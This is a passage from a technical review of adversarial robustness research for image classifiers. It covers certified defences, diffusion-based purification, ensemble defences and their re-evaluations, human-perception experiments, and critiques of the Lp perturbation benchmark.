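| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

### Why smoothing weakens for L-infinity

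These guarantees are for L2, whereas the main benchmarks limit the L-infinity size of a change. Changing every value in an image by $\epsilon$ produces a change of L2 size $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. An ImageNet picture cropped to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 1 covers all L-infinity changes only up to 0.66/255.

Covering the usual L∞ perturbation of 4/255 on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of about 6.1. If the winning label gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up gets the rest, the noise must have a standard deviation of 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A standard deviation of 1.0 already reduces clean accuracy to 44%. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation for 8/255 gives a standard deviation of 0.75.

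A different kind of noise does not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that if noise is drawn independently for each pixel value at a fixed noise level, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks faster, like $1/d$.

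Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, for any noise distribution, guaranteeing a fixed L-infinity radius requires the variance of the noise on nearly every pixel value to grow in proportion to $d$, the number of pixel values in the image.

The theorem is less restrictive for small images than the paper's title suggests. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a gap of 50 percentage points between the top two labels, it requires an average noise level of only about 0.09. Higher resolution also helps the defender. Doubling an image's width and height replaces each pixel with four, and averaging those four cuts the noise in half. The larger image can therefore tolerate twice the noise, which offsets the doubling of $\sqrt{d}$.

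The theorem also assumes that the noise works for every possible classifier, so a certificate that uses more information about the classifier can avoid its limit. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one that takes a second vote under a different noise distribution and can certify an L2 radius that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a method that adds noise in lower-dimensional parts of the image, but its guarantee is also for L2.

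### Networks with bounded sensitivity

The other main route to a certificate is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. If the Lipschitz constant $L$ is known, a single forward pass gives a guaranteed L2 radius:

$$R=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With $L=1$ and top scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the radius is $0.7/1.414\approx0.49$. There is no sampling and no chance of error.

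The easily computed bound on $L$ is the product of the layers' separate constants, which makes it useless for an ordinary network. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024 and reduce the radius in the example to 0.0005. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change. They favour orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, because the product is then close to the true value of $L$.

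Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes so much computation that most of these networks had no more than 32 million weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced this computation by multiplying each matrix by a small rotation at every update. They approximated the rotation with a few matrix multiplications and corrected the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also replaced the usual image filters with shifts of the picture, having proved that no other filter applied to one channel at a time preserves all distances.

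This made it possible to train networks with 1 to 2 billion weights. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier networks of this type, and it kept rising with model size. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) argues that certified networks need about ten times more data and larger models than they have had. If so, they are limited by data and model size, as adversarial training is.

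The next table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. The certified L-infinity results come from interval methods, and the L2 result comes from a network with bounded sensitivity.

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255 | 62.7% | 91.7% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 35.3% | 73.7% |
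| L2 0.42 (certified), 0.5 (attacked) | 42.5% | 82.3% |

Part of each gap could come from comparing the certified networks' proven accuracy with the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack. But the certified networks also have low accuracy under attack, at most 35.7% for the interval networks and 21.0% for the bounded-sensitivity network at 8/255. Certification has therefore not beaten adversarial training at the standard budget by either measure.

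### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the attack from the picture without changing the classifier. PixelDefend attempted this in 2018 and ended at 9% accuracy under attack. DiffPure, from 2022, adds noise to the picture to drown out the attacker's small changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise must be strong enough to drown out the attack but not so strong that it erases the object, because the diffusion model may then draw something else in its place.

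A purifier seems very robust when tested with an attack that doesn't account for it. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that just converting AutoAttack's images back to whole-number pixel values stopped about 38% of them from fooling the classifier. To test a purifier properly, an attack has to compute the gradient through the entire purification process and average it over the random noise.

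DiffPure initially reported 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that used an approximate gradient. A later evaluation with the same classifier but a more accurate gradient reduced this to 47%. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new purifier and collected results for several others. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255, with WideResNet-70-16 as the classifier throughout.

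| Defence | AutoAttack | PGD (averaged over noise for purifiers) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 2022 | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| Purifier with eight runs per image, 2023 | 70.3% | 56.9% |
| NADD, 2026 | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra photographs, 2021 | 66.6% | 70.0% |

AutoAttack is, as expected, the stronger of the two attacks on the adversarially trained network, but it is the weaker one on every purifier. NADD beats the 2021 network by four points when both are judged by AutoAttack alone. When each defence is judged by the lower of its two scores, NADD trails that network by more than six points and the 2024 record by almost 14.

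NADD adds more noise than earlier purifiers. To keep the object recognisable, it pulls the picture during cleaning towards a random point near the original. This point is close enough to preserve the content but too far away to restore the attack. NADD has to stop pulling before the last step. When Nguyen and colleagues let it continue to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attacker's changes.

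On ImageNet, NADD scored 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues called this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The best adversarially trained model in their comparison scored 39.11%, but AdvXL had reached 71.0% in 2024.

Purification comes closest to adversarial training on L2, perhaps because it is not trained for one kind of change to the image. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the purification method NADD had a lower score of 82.2%, compared with 82.3% for an adversarially trained network from 2021. NADD's scores come from 512 test images, too few for a difference of 0.1 percentage points to be meaningful.

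### Classifying with an image generator

A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the program adds noise to the picture, then uses the model to remove the noise once for each class, with that class's label as input. It chooses the class whose reconstruction is most similar to the original. The model should restore a noisy picture of a cat better with the label "cat" than with the label "truck".

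These generative classifiers make errors that resemble people's, and researchers can combine them with randomized smoothing to obtain certificates. However, they require much more computation than an ordinary classifier, which needs one pass per image. They need ten reconstructions per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, each with repeated passes through a large model. Huang and colleagues say this makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. It therefore remains unclear whether generative classifiers can beat adversarial training under an equally strong attack.

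Some methods use less computation to classify images with a diffusion model. One trains a simple classifier on the diffusion model's internal values, but its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the noise. Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the diffusion model's encoder, the part that turns an image into those internal values. It reached 55.76% on CIFAR-10, about two points less than a WideResNet that learned from the same diffusion model's features.

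### More computation for each image

Smoothing, purification and generative classifiers all use far more computation per image than a single forward pass, but adding still more often helps little. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) attacked smoothed classifiers that used different numbers of noisy copies of each image. With about five or more copies, it made no difference whether the noise was random or the same every time. They concluded that the protection comes from combining several answers, and that unpredictability adds nothing.

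Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a classifier labels a particular image correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it does so 100 times in a row is 37%.

Among purifiers, a better method improved robustness more than extra runs did. The 2023 purifier takes 47 seconds to do its eight runs on an ImageNet picture with an Nvidia H100 chip, while NADD takes 1.08 seconds for one run and is more robust. Letting a model reason for longer also has limited benefit on images, since McDonald and colleagues found that it helped mainly after adversarial training.

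Slow defences are also slow to test. A 20-step attack that averages over 20 noise draws at each step needs 400 purifications per image. That would take about seven minutes with NADD and more than five hours with the eight-run purifier, not counting the time to compute gradients. This is one reason evaluators test purifiers on a few hundred images and use fewer attack steps on ImageNet.

### An ensemble modelled on the eye

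In August 2024, a design inspired by biology appeared to match the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based *Ensemble everything everywhere* on the observation that people never see an object as one fixed grid of pixels, because the eye constantly makes tiny movements and its resolution decreases away from the centre of vision.

The network receives four versions of each picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each altered by random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. Separate classifiers also predict the label from its internal layers. An attack that changes the final layer's prediction to "car" often leaves the predictions from earlier layers at "dog", so a vote across the layers can still return "dog".

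Fort and Lakshminarayanan invented a rule called CrossMax to combine the layers' scores. Suppose three layers give "dog" scores of 5, 5 and 5, and "car" scores of 1, 1 and 100. If the scores were averaged, "car" would win because of the single 100. CrossMax first rescales the scores, then takes the middle or third-highest value for each class, so one extreme score cannot decide the result.

The design scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. With light adversarial training, it scored about 78% and 51%, which would still be records in 2026. Attacks on it also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which many researchers regard as a sign of real robustness.

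Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the published code to train the version without adversarial training and found severe gradient masking. Their CIFAR-10 copy scored 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Attack images made against a version that used a plain average in place of CrossMax cut the real defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the random changes gave 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss gave 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%. They used 100 test images and repeated each test ten times. The adversarially trained versions were not public, so they did not test the figures of 78% and 51% in this way.

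The first version of the re-evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero, had a serious error of its own. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget from the previous round's image instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how he found the error, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected.

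Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of its network, and kept within the proper perturbation budget. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100, about half the 42.66% that adversarial training had reached in 2023.

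## Whether human vision resists the same small changes, 2018 to 2026

Some attacks on the multi-resolution ensemble also changed what people saw. Fort reported that people overwhelmingly took an altered picture of a house for a road, as the model did, and an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. The attacks changed no pixel value in these pictures by more than 8/255.

The benchmark is based on the assumption that people would label every attacked image correctly. If that is true, the record accuracy of 74% leaves classifiers 26 points short of human performance. The gap is smaller if people would also mislabel some of the images. Researchers have tested people since 2018, but mostly with larger changes than the benchmark allows or with other kinds of images.

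People can notice a change to a picture and still label the picture correctly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether pictures had been altered. Its instructions used a change of 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, as the example of a highly altered picture, and 1/255 as the example of a change that is hard to spot. Changes at the standard budget are therefore visible, so human resistance to them should be judged by whether people still give the right label.

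### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran the first careful test of whether these small changes also fool people. They could not compute a gradient through a brain, so they attacked ten networks at once, hoping that a change that fooled all ten would also fool people. They made some of the networks see more like people by adding a first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does.

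The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of random patterns. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

A change that large might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers added the same change upside down, which is equally strong but no longer lines up with the object. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real attack than with the flipped one. The figures were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give the size of the effect as 4 to 9 percentage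 points more errors than with the control. (Their first experiment has the same number of people in every group and appears to use the same data.)

In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, so the change did more than make the picture harder to recognize.

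Elsayed and colleagues judged that their changes generally did not fool people who had time to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. They thought the attack might simply have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

Two explanations could account for why extra time helps. The brain's many feedback connections, which ordinary image classifiers lack, take time to act and may make people truly more robust. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as easy to fool, but not with changes designed for networks without feedback. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

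### Small biases with no time limit

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants, who viewed pictures that had fooled a classifier, with no time limit. Most of the experiments asked people to guess the classifier's answer. In the first, people chose between the classifier's label for a meaningless pattern and a random label, and picked the classifier's label 74% of the time.

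Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that much of this agreement came from educated guessing. For example, a classifier had labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano". People can easily pick "volcano" if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves, but not if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". When people chose among four competing labels like these for each of ten pictures, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

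These experiments provide little evidence about Lp robustness, because most of the pictures were abstract patterns or had obvious alterations. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see the attacker's label in a photograph with tiny changes to every pixel. They suggested that the eye may be unable to resolve such changes, whereas a classifier receives the exact pixel values. If so, people resist the attack because they cannot see the changes, and their resistance is not evidence of how the brain recognises objects.

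Veerabadran and colleagues later ran experiments that came much closer to the benchmark. They used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 and tested nearly 400 people in each of three experiments. Two altered versions of one photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose between them. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and the participant had to say which looked more like a cat.

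In 53% to 57% of trials, averaged over the four budgets, people chose the version that the networks would have chosen. The bias was detectable even at 2/255. In the experiment with two target classes, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials at that budget, while a neural network that the researchers had not used to make the attack agreed on 85.3%.

The small changes biased participants' forced choices but did not stop them from recognising the picture. When participants had to label a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even when the changes were as large as 16/255. Attacks designed for ordinary networks therefore affect people slightly but rarely change their answers, so these networks clearly lack a robustness that people have.

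### Recordings from a monkey's brain

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial attacks on a brain more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Each site picks up the activity of several neurons.

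The researchers started with an adversarially trained network as a model of the 21 sites and ran PGD on it to find image changes that should strongly raise or lower a site's activity. The monkey saw the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each. The researchers then retrained the model on the recorded responses and repeated the procedure with new pictures over six days.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive to these changes than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the category that excited a site least, such as dogs, and altered them until the site responded as strongly as it did to the category that excited it most. This took an average L2 change of 4.0, or about 2.6/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. People can hardly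 see the smallest changes in the study. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two pictures were identical. With an L2 change of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, pointed out that a system can be robust even if its parts are not, so perception can be robust even if individual neurons are fragile. They assumed that the monkey still saw a dog, in which case the brain must identify objects from the combined activity of many neurons. Guo and colleagues had also suggested that the brain might correct the neurons' errors at a later stage, but they had not ruled out that object recognition in primates is fragile.

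*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that nearly imperceptible image changes can also shift the activity of a group of neural sites in a chosen direction. This weakens the idea that errors at single sites cancel out across the group. But the evidence is about neurons, and the best way to find out whether a change alters perception is to ask people what they see.

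### Changes that people fall for

Earlier studies had mostly used ordinary networks to generate the image changes they tested on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks instead, and the resulting changes had a far larger effect. The study's 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

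At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same budget. The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing times alone do not explain them.

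The L2 budget of 30 was equivalent to about 20/255 if spread evenly, five times the usual ImageNet limit and ten times what the network was trained to resist. Guo and colleagues had cited earlier work showing that an L2 budget above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting another object into the picture. At 30, one could reasonably say that the altered picture shows a different animal and that the participants were right.

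Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that people cannot see, so an attacker has to alter features that people also use. As classifiers improve, the attacks that still succeed become more likely to change what the picture shows.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second network of the same type, trained separately, that the attack had not targeted. People needed a change about twice as large to make as many errors as this network, a much smaller gap than the experiments with ordinary networks had suggested.

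### Testing people on the benchmark's own images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people at the benchmark's budget of 8/255. Their record model had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Working at their own pace over several days, three people labelled the attacked version of each of those images and rated their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts pictures, also labelled the attacked images.

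The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and each was at least 21% less accurate. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image invalid if it no longer visibly showed its labelled object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

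About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the model. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The others were too ambiguous to show a clear object.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would classify all the other 7,371 images correctly. The table shows the calculation. The split of human answers between valid and invalid images is derived from their published percentages.

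| Attacked test images | Number | Correct, record model | Correct, average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 7,371 | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) |
| Model wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 0 | about 1,574 |
| Model wrong, image invalid | 727 | 0 | about 101 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,371 (73.71%) | about 9,046 (90.46%) |

The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly, or 64%. The estimate of 90.46% is close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts for perfect training images, though that ceiling varies by several percentage points depending on the formula.

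Invalid images account for 28% of the best model's errors. Excluding them raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. People could still recognize the correct object in most of the images that the model misclassified.

The count of 727 is also uncertain because all three viewers belonged to the research team, and other people might have recognised more or fewer of the objects. An invalid image can also pass the rule by chance. If four raters guess at random among ten labels, at least two will be right about 5% of the time.

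Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images either. If people mislabelled 3% of them, the human estimate would fall to about 88.2%.

A more serious problem is that the attack targeted the model and not the viewers. The same calculation gives GPT-4 an accuracy of 85.31%, well above the record model's, but Bartoldson and colleagues warned that this does not make GPT-4 more robust, because nobody had designed the images to fool it. The human figure likewise measures how often people could still recognize images altered to fool a model, not how well they would do on images altered to fool them.

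Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step PGD attack used in adversarial training could change an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The image keeps the label "horse", so the classifier is trained on a label that may no longer be correct. They gave one example and did not measure how common this is.

### Pictures on which robust models disagree

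If adversarial training makes classifiers depend on the features that people use, robust classifiers might categorize most images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four robust ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The models' accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

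The researchers paired the models and searched for pictures that the two models in a pair confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They adjusted the input of an image generator until the two models classified its output differently, rather than altering photographs. This gave 1,008 pictures, all with object-like shapes, though some were hard to describe.

Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture. The table compares how often different predictors matched an individual person's answer.

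| Predictor | Match with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures made to set it against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four models, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models, on all pictures (average) | 67.3% |
| Another individual person, on all pictures (average) | 81.3% |

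The 50% average in the first row is less bad than it sounds, because the design guarantees it. The two models in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person's choice matches exactly one of them. One model could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation, a model that shared people's categories would have matched their answers about 86% of the time, and the other models would have fallen well below 50%. None of the four models tested came close to 86%, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

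The 17 other models give a fairer measure of the gap because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the pictures. These models agreed with a person 14 points less often than another person did. The more robust models among them agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

The models' answers to these pictures do not count as failures of Lp robustness, because the pictures are not small changes to photographs. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer the same close to each training image, but does not directly constrain its answers for pictures further away. Gaziv and colleagues showed that robust networks share some important features with human vision. The new study shows that the two still categorize pictures quite differently, and that a higher RobustBench score does not bring a model closer to human vision.

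### Why nobody can attack a person with full access

Evaluators can give an attacker complete knowledge of a classifier, but not of a person. PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and no one has the list of a brain's weights needed to compute it.

Measuring the slope for a person by trial and error would be impractical. A researcher would have to alter each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and record how the person's answers shift. People give labels rather than precise scores, and their labels vary, so estimating how often someone says "cat" to within about a percentage point takes some 2,500 answers. Measuring the slope once would therefore take 7.7 million answers, or 89 days at one answer per second, and PGD needs a new slope at every step. Changing a single value would also probably shift the answers by far less than a percentage point, too little to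 detect with 2,500 answers, and the person would remember the picture. Square Attack can work with 5,000 queries because it uses a classifier's exact scores.

Researchers therefore attack a network as a substitute for the person, and the results depend on how good the substitute is. In the monkey experiment, the effect of an L2 change of 1 grew 2.7 times between the second and sixth days, as the model of the neurons improved. The neurons' sensitivity had presumably stayed about the same, and the early attacks had missed most of it. In the experiments on people, replacing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones similarly strengthened the attacks.

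Such an attack proves that people have a weakness if it fools them, but its failure doesn't prove that they are robust, because the substitute may be too unlike them. Reznik and colleagues add that each person may have weaknesses of their own, which would stay hidden because researchers cannot easily tailor an attack to one observer.

The fairest comparisons use attacks designed against neither the person nor the network being tested. In these comparisons, people are far more robust than ordinary networks, but only about twice as robust as the adversarially trained networks of Gaziv and colleagues. Nobody has made this comparison with the best CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

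The human estimate of 90.46% is therefore probably too high for a person whom the attack targeted, and nobody knows by how much. The 1,902 valid images still count as failures of the record model, since a better classifier could have recognised the object in nearly all of them. But an attacker would choose different changes for the better classifier, and the human tests do not show that any classifier or person could withstand every attack designed for them.

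## Whether the benchmark measured the right thing, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, critics have argued that the field chose the wrong target, because real attackers have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Others have shown that many reported improvements were too small to mean much. The measurements largely support both complaints, but it is much less clear that a different benchmark would have led to faster progress.

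### What attackers can actually do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may make only a small Lp change to it. They looked for a real system that someone would want to attack this way and found no convincing case in which the change had to be invisible.

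Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will accept a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. Spammers who put their advertisements in images draw the whole image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Papers on defences often mentioned subtly altered stop signs that could make self-driving cars crash, but an attacker can also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway because wind also blows them over.

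The rules also leave out the simplest attack, which is to submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary images, as Bunzel's comparison showed. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence that causes more of these errors probably makes a system less secure.

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the 2014 paper that argued for L-infinity, but he disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He thought that how easily an attacker can find and reuse an error matters more for security than how many errors there are. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in most undefended networks almost every time, however rare such errors are among all possible images.

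The critique also included a small experiment on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the attack rules it was designed to withstand. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background without limit, but not the digit or the pixels next to it. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which requires no access to the network. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

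### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier can also be too robust. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, the classifier should change its answer, but the benchmark still counts "3" as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such changes on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each digit, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the perturbation budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

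At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. At 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used, the figures were 21% and 26%.

The researchers ran these images through a network proven to be at least 87% accurate at a budget of 0.4. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label, which is now wrong for many of these images.

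Undefended networks did better on this test than adversarially trained ones. On the images that the program had altered within a budget of 0.3 and people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Training at larger budgets made networks more vulnerable, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one.

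Tramèr and colleagues think such insensitive networks score well on ordinary digits because MNIST is narrow, with digits that are all centred and cleaned up. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 do not affect that number much. People do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels, so an attacker can change the digit they see while keeping the count nearly the same.

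All these measurements come from MNIST, the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to resist changes this large. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the standard budget, reliably fooled people. Some images do lose their visible label at the standard 8/255, as the invalid images among the record model's errors showed. But the concern here is images that the model got "right" by keeping a label that no longer fits. Those would be among the 7,371 attacked images that nobody showed to people, so the size of the problem at the standard budget is unknown.

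### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

According to the 2018 critique, Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant small Lp changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would also work on other problems. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues measured how well robustness to Lp changes carried over to other attacks. They adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes using L-infinity and L2 attacks, then tested them against six others. These warped the picture, altered its JPEG compression, made L1 changes, or added fog, snow or striped noise, always choosing the details to cause as many errors as possible.

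A score of 100 means that a network did as well against an attack as the best networks trained specifically to resist it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
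| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 together, largest budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, L-infinity training tripled the score against attacks absent from training. Some robustness therefore transferred, but the score was still less than half of what specialised training achieves. Training at 16/255 gave a higher L-infinity score but lower scores on the other attacks, so measuring only L-infinity would have made a narrower defence look better. L2 training transferred better, and adding L-infinity training to it doubled the computation and raised the score by 0.2.

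Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical problem, a classifier has to give up some robustness to one kind of change to gain robustness to another. When they trained MNIST networks against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, robust accuracy was only 50%, partly because of gradient masking. An attacker can also rotate a picture and then change its pixels. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) noted that few researchers had studied such combined attacks, and some earlier work had weakened them by making the attacker split a single budget between the two changes.

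*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), the widest test on CIFAR-10, gave the worst results. It tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and scored each model relative to a small network trained on the attack in question. The best model averaged 67.76 out of 100 over all 180 attacks. No model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack, which means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, when random guessing would give 10%. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist.

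Accidental damage to images is a milder test. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs and found that the more adversarially robust ones also tended to do better on images with common kinds of damage, except for changes in contrast. Because the comparison is between designs, it is not evidence that adversarial training itself helps with damaged images.

### The case for small-norm robustness

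In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues admitted that the practical impact of this research was unclear, but still defended it. Like Carlini and colleagues in 2019, they regarded Lp robustness as a minimum requirement for safety.

This argument holds as long as the small changes don't alter the true label. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, they often do, so a good classifier must fail the Lp test on some images. The argument is therefore much stronger for small budgets than for large ones.

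Defenders of the Lp benchmark also argue that nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool it along with the classifier. Critics agree that the problem is hard. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a program with such a measure could give each picture the label of its nearest known example. Any practical benchmark therefore has to use an imperfect measure of similarity, and Lp distance is at least easy to compute.

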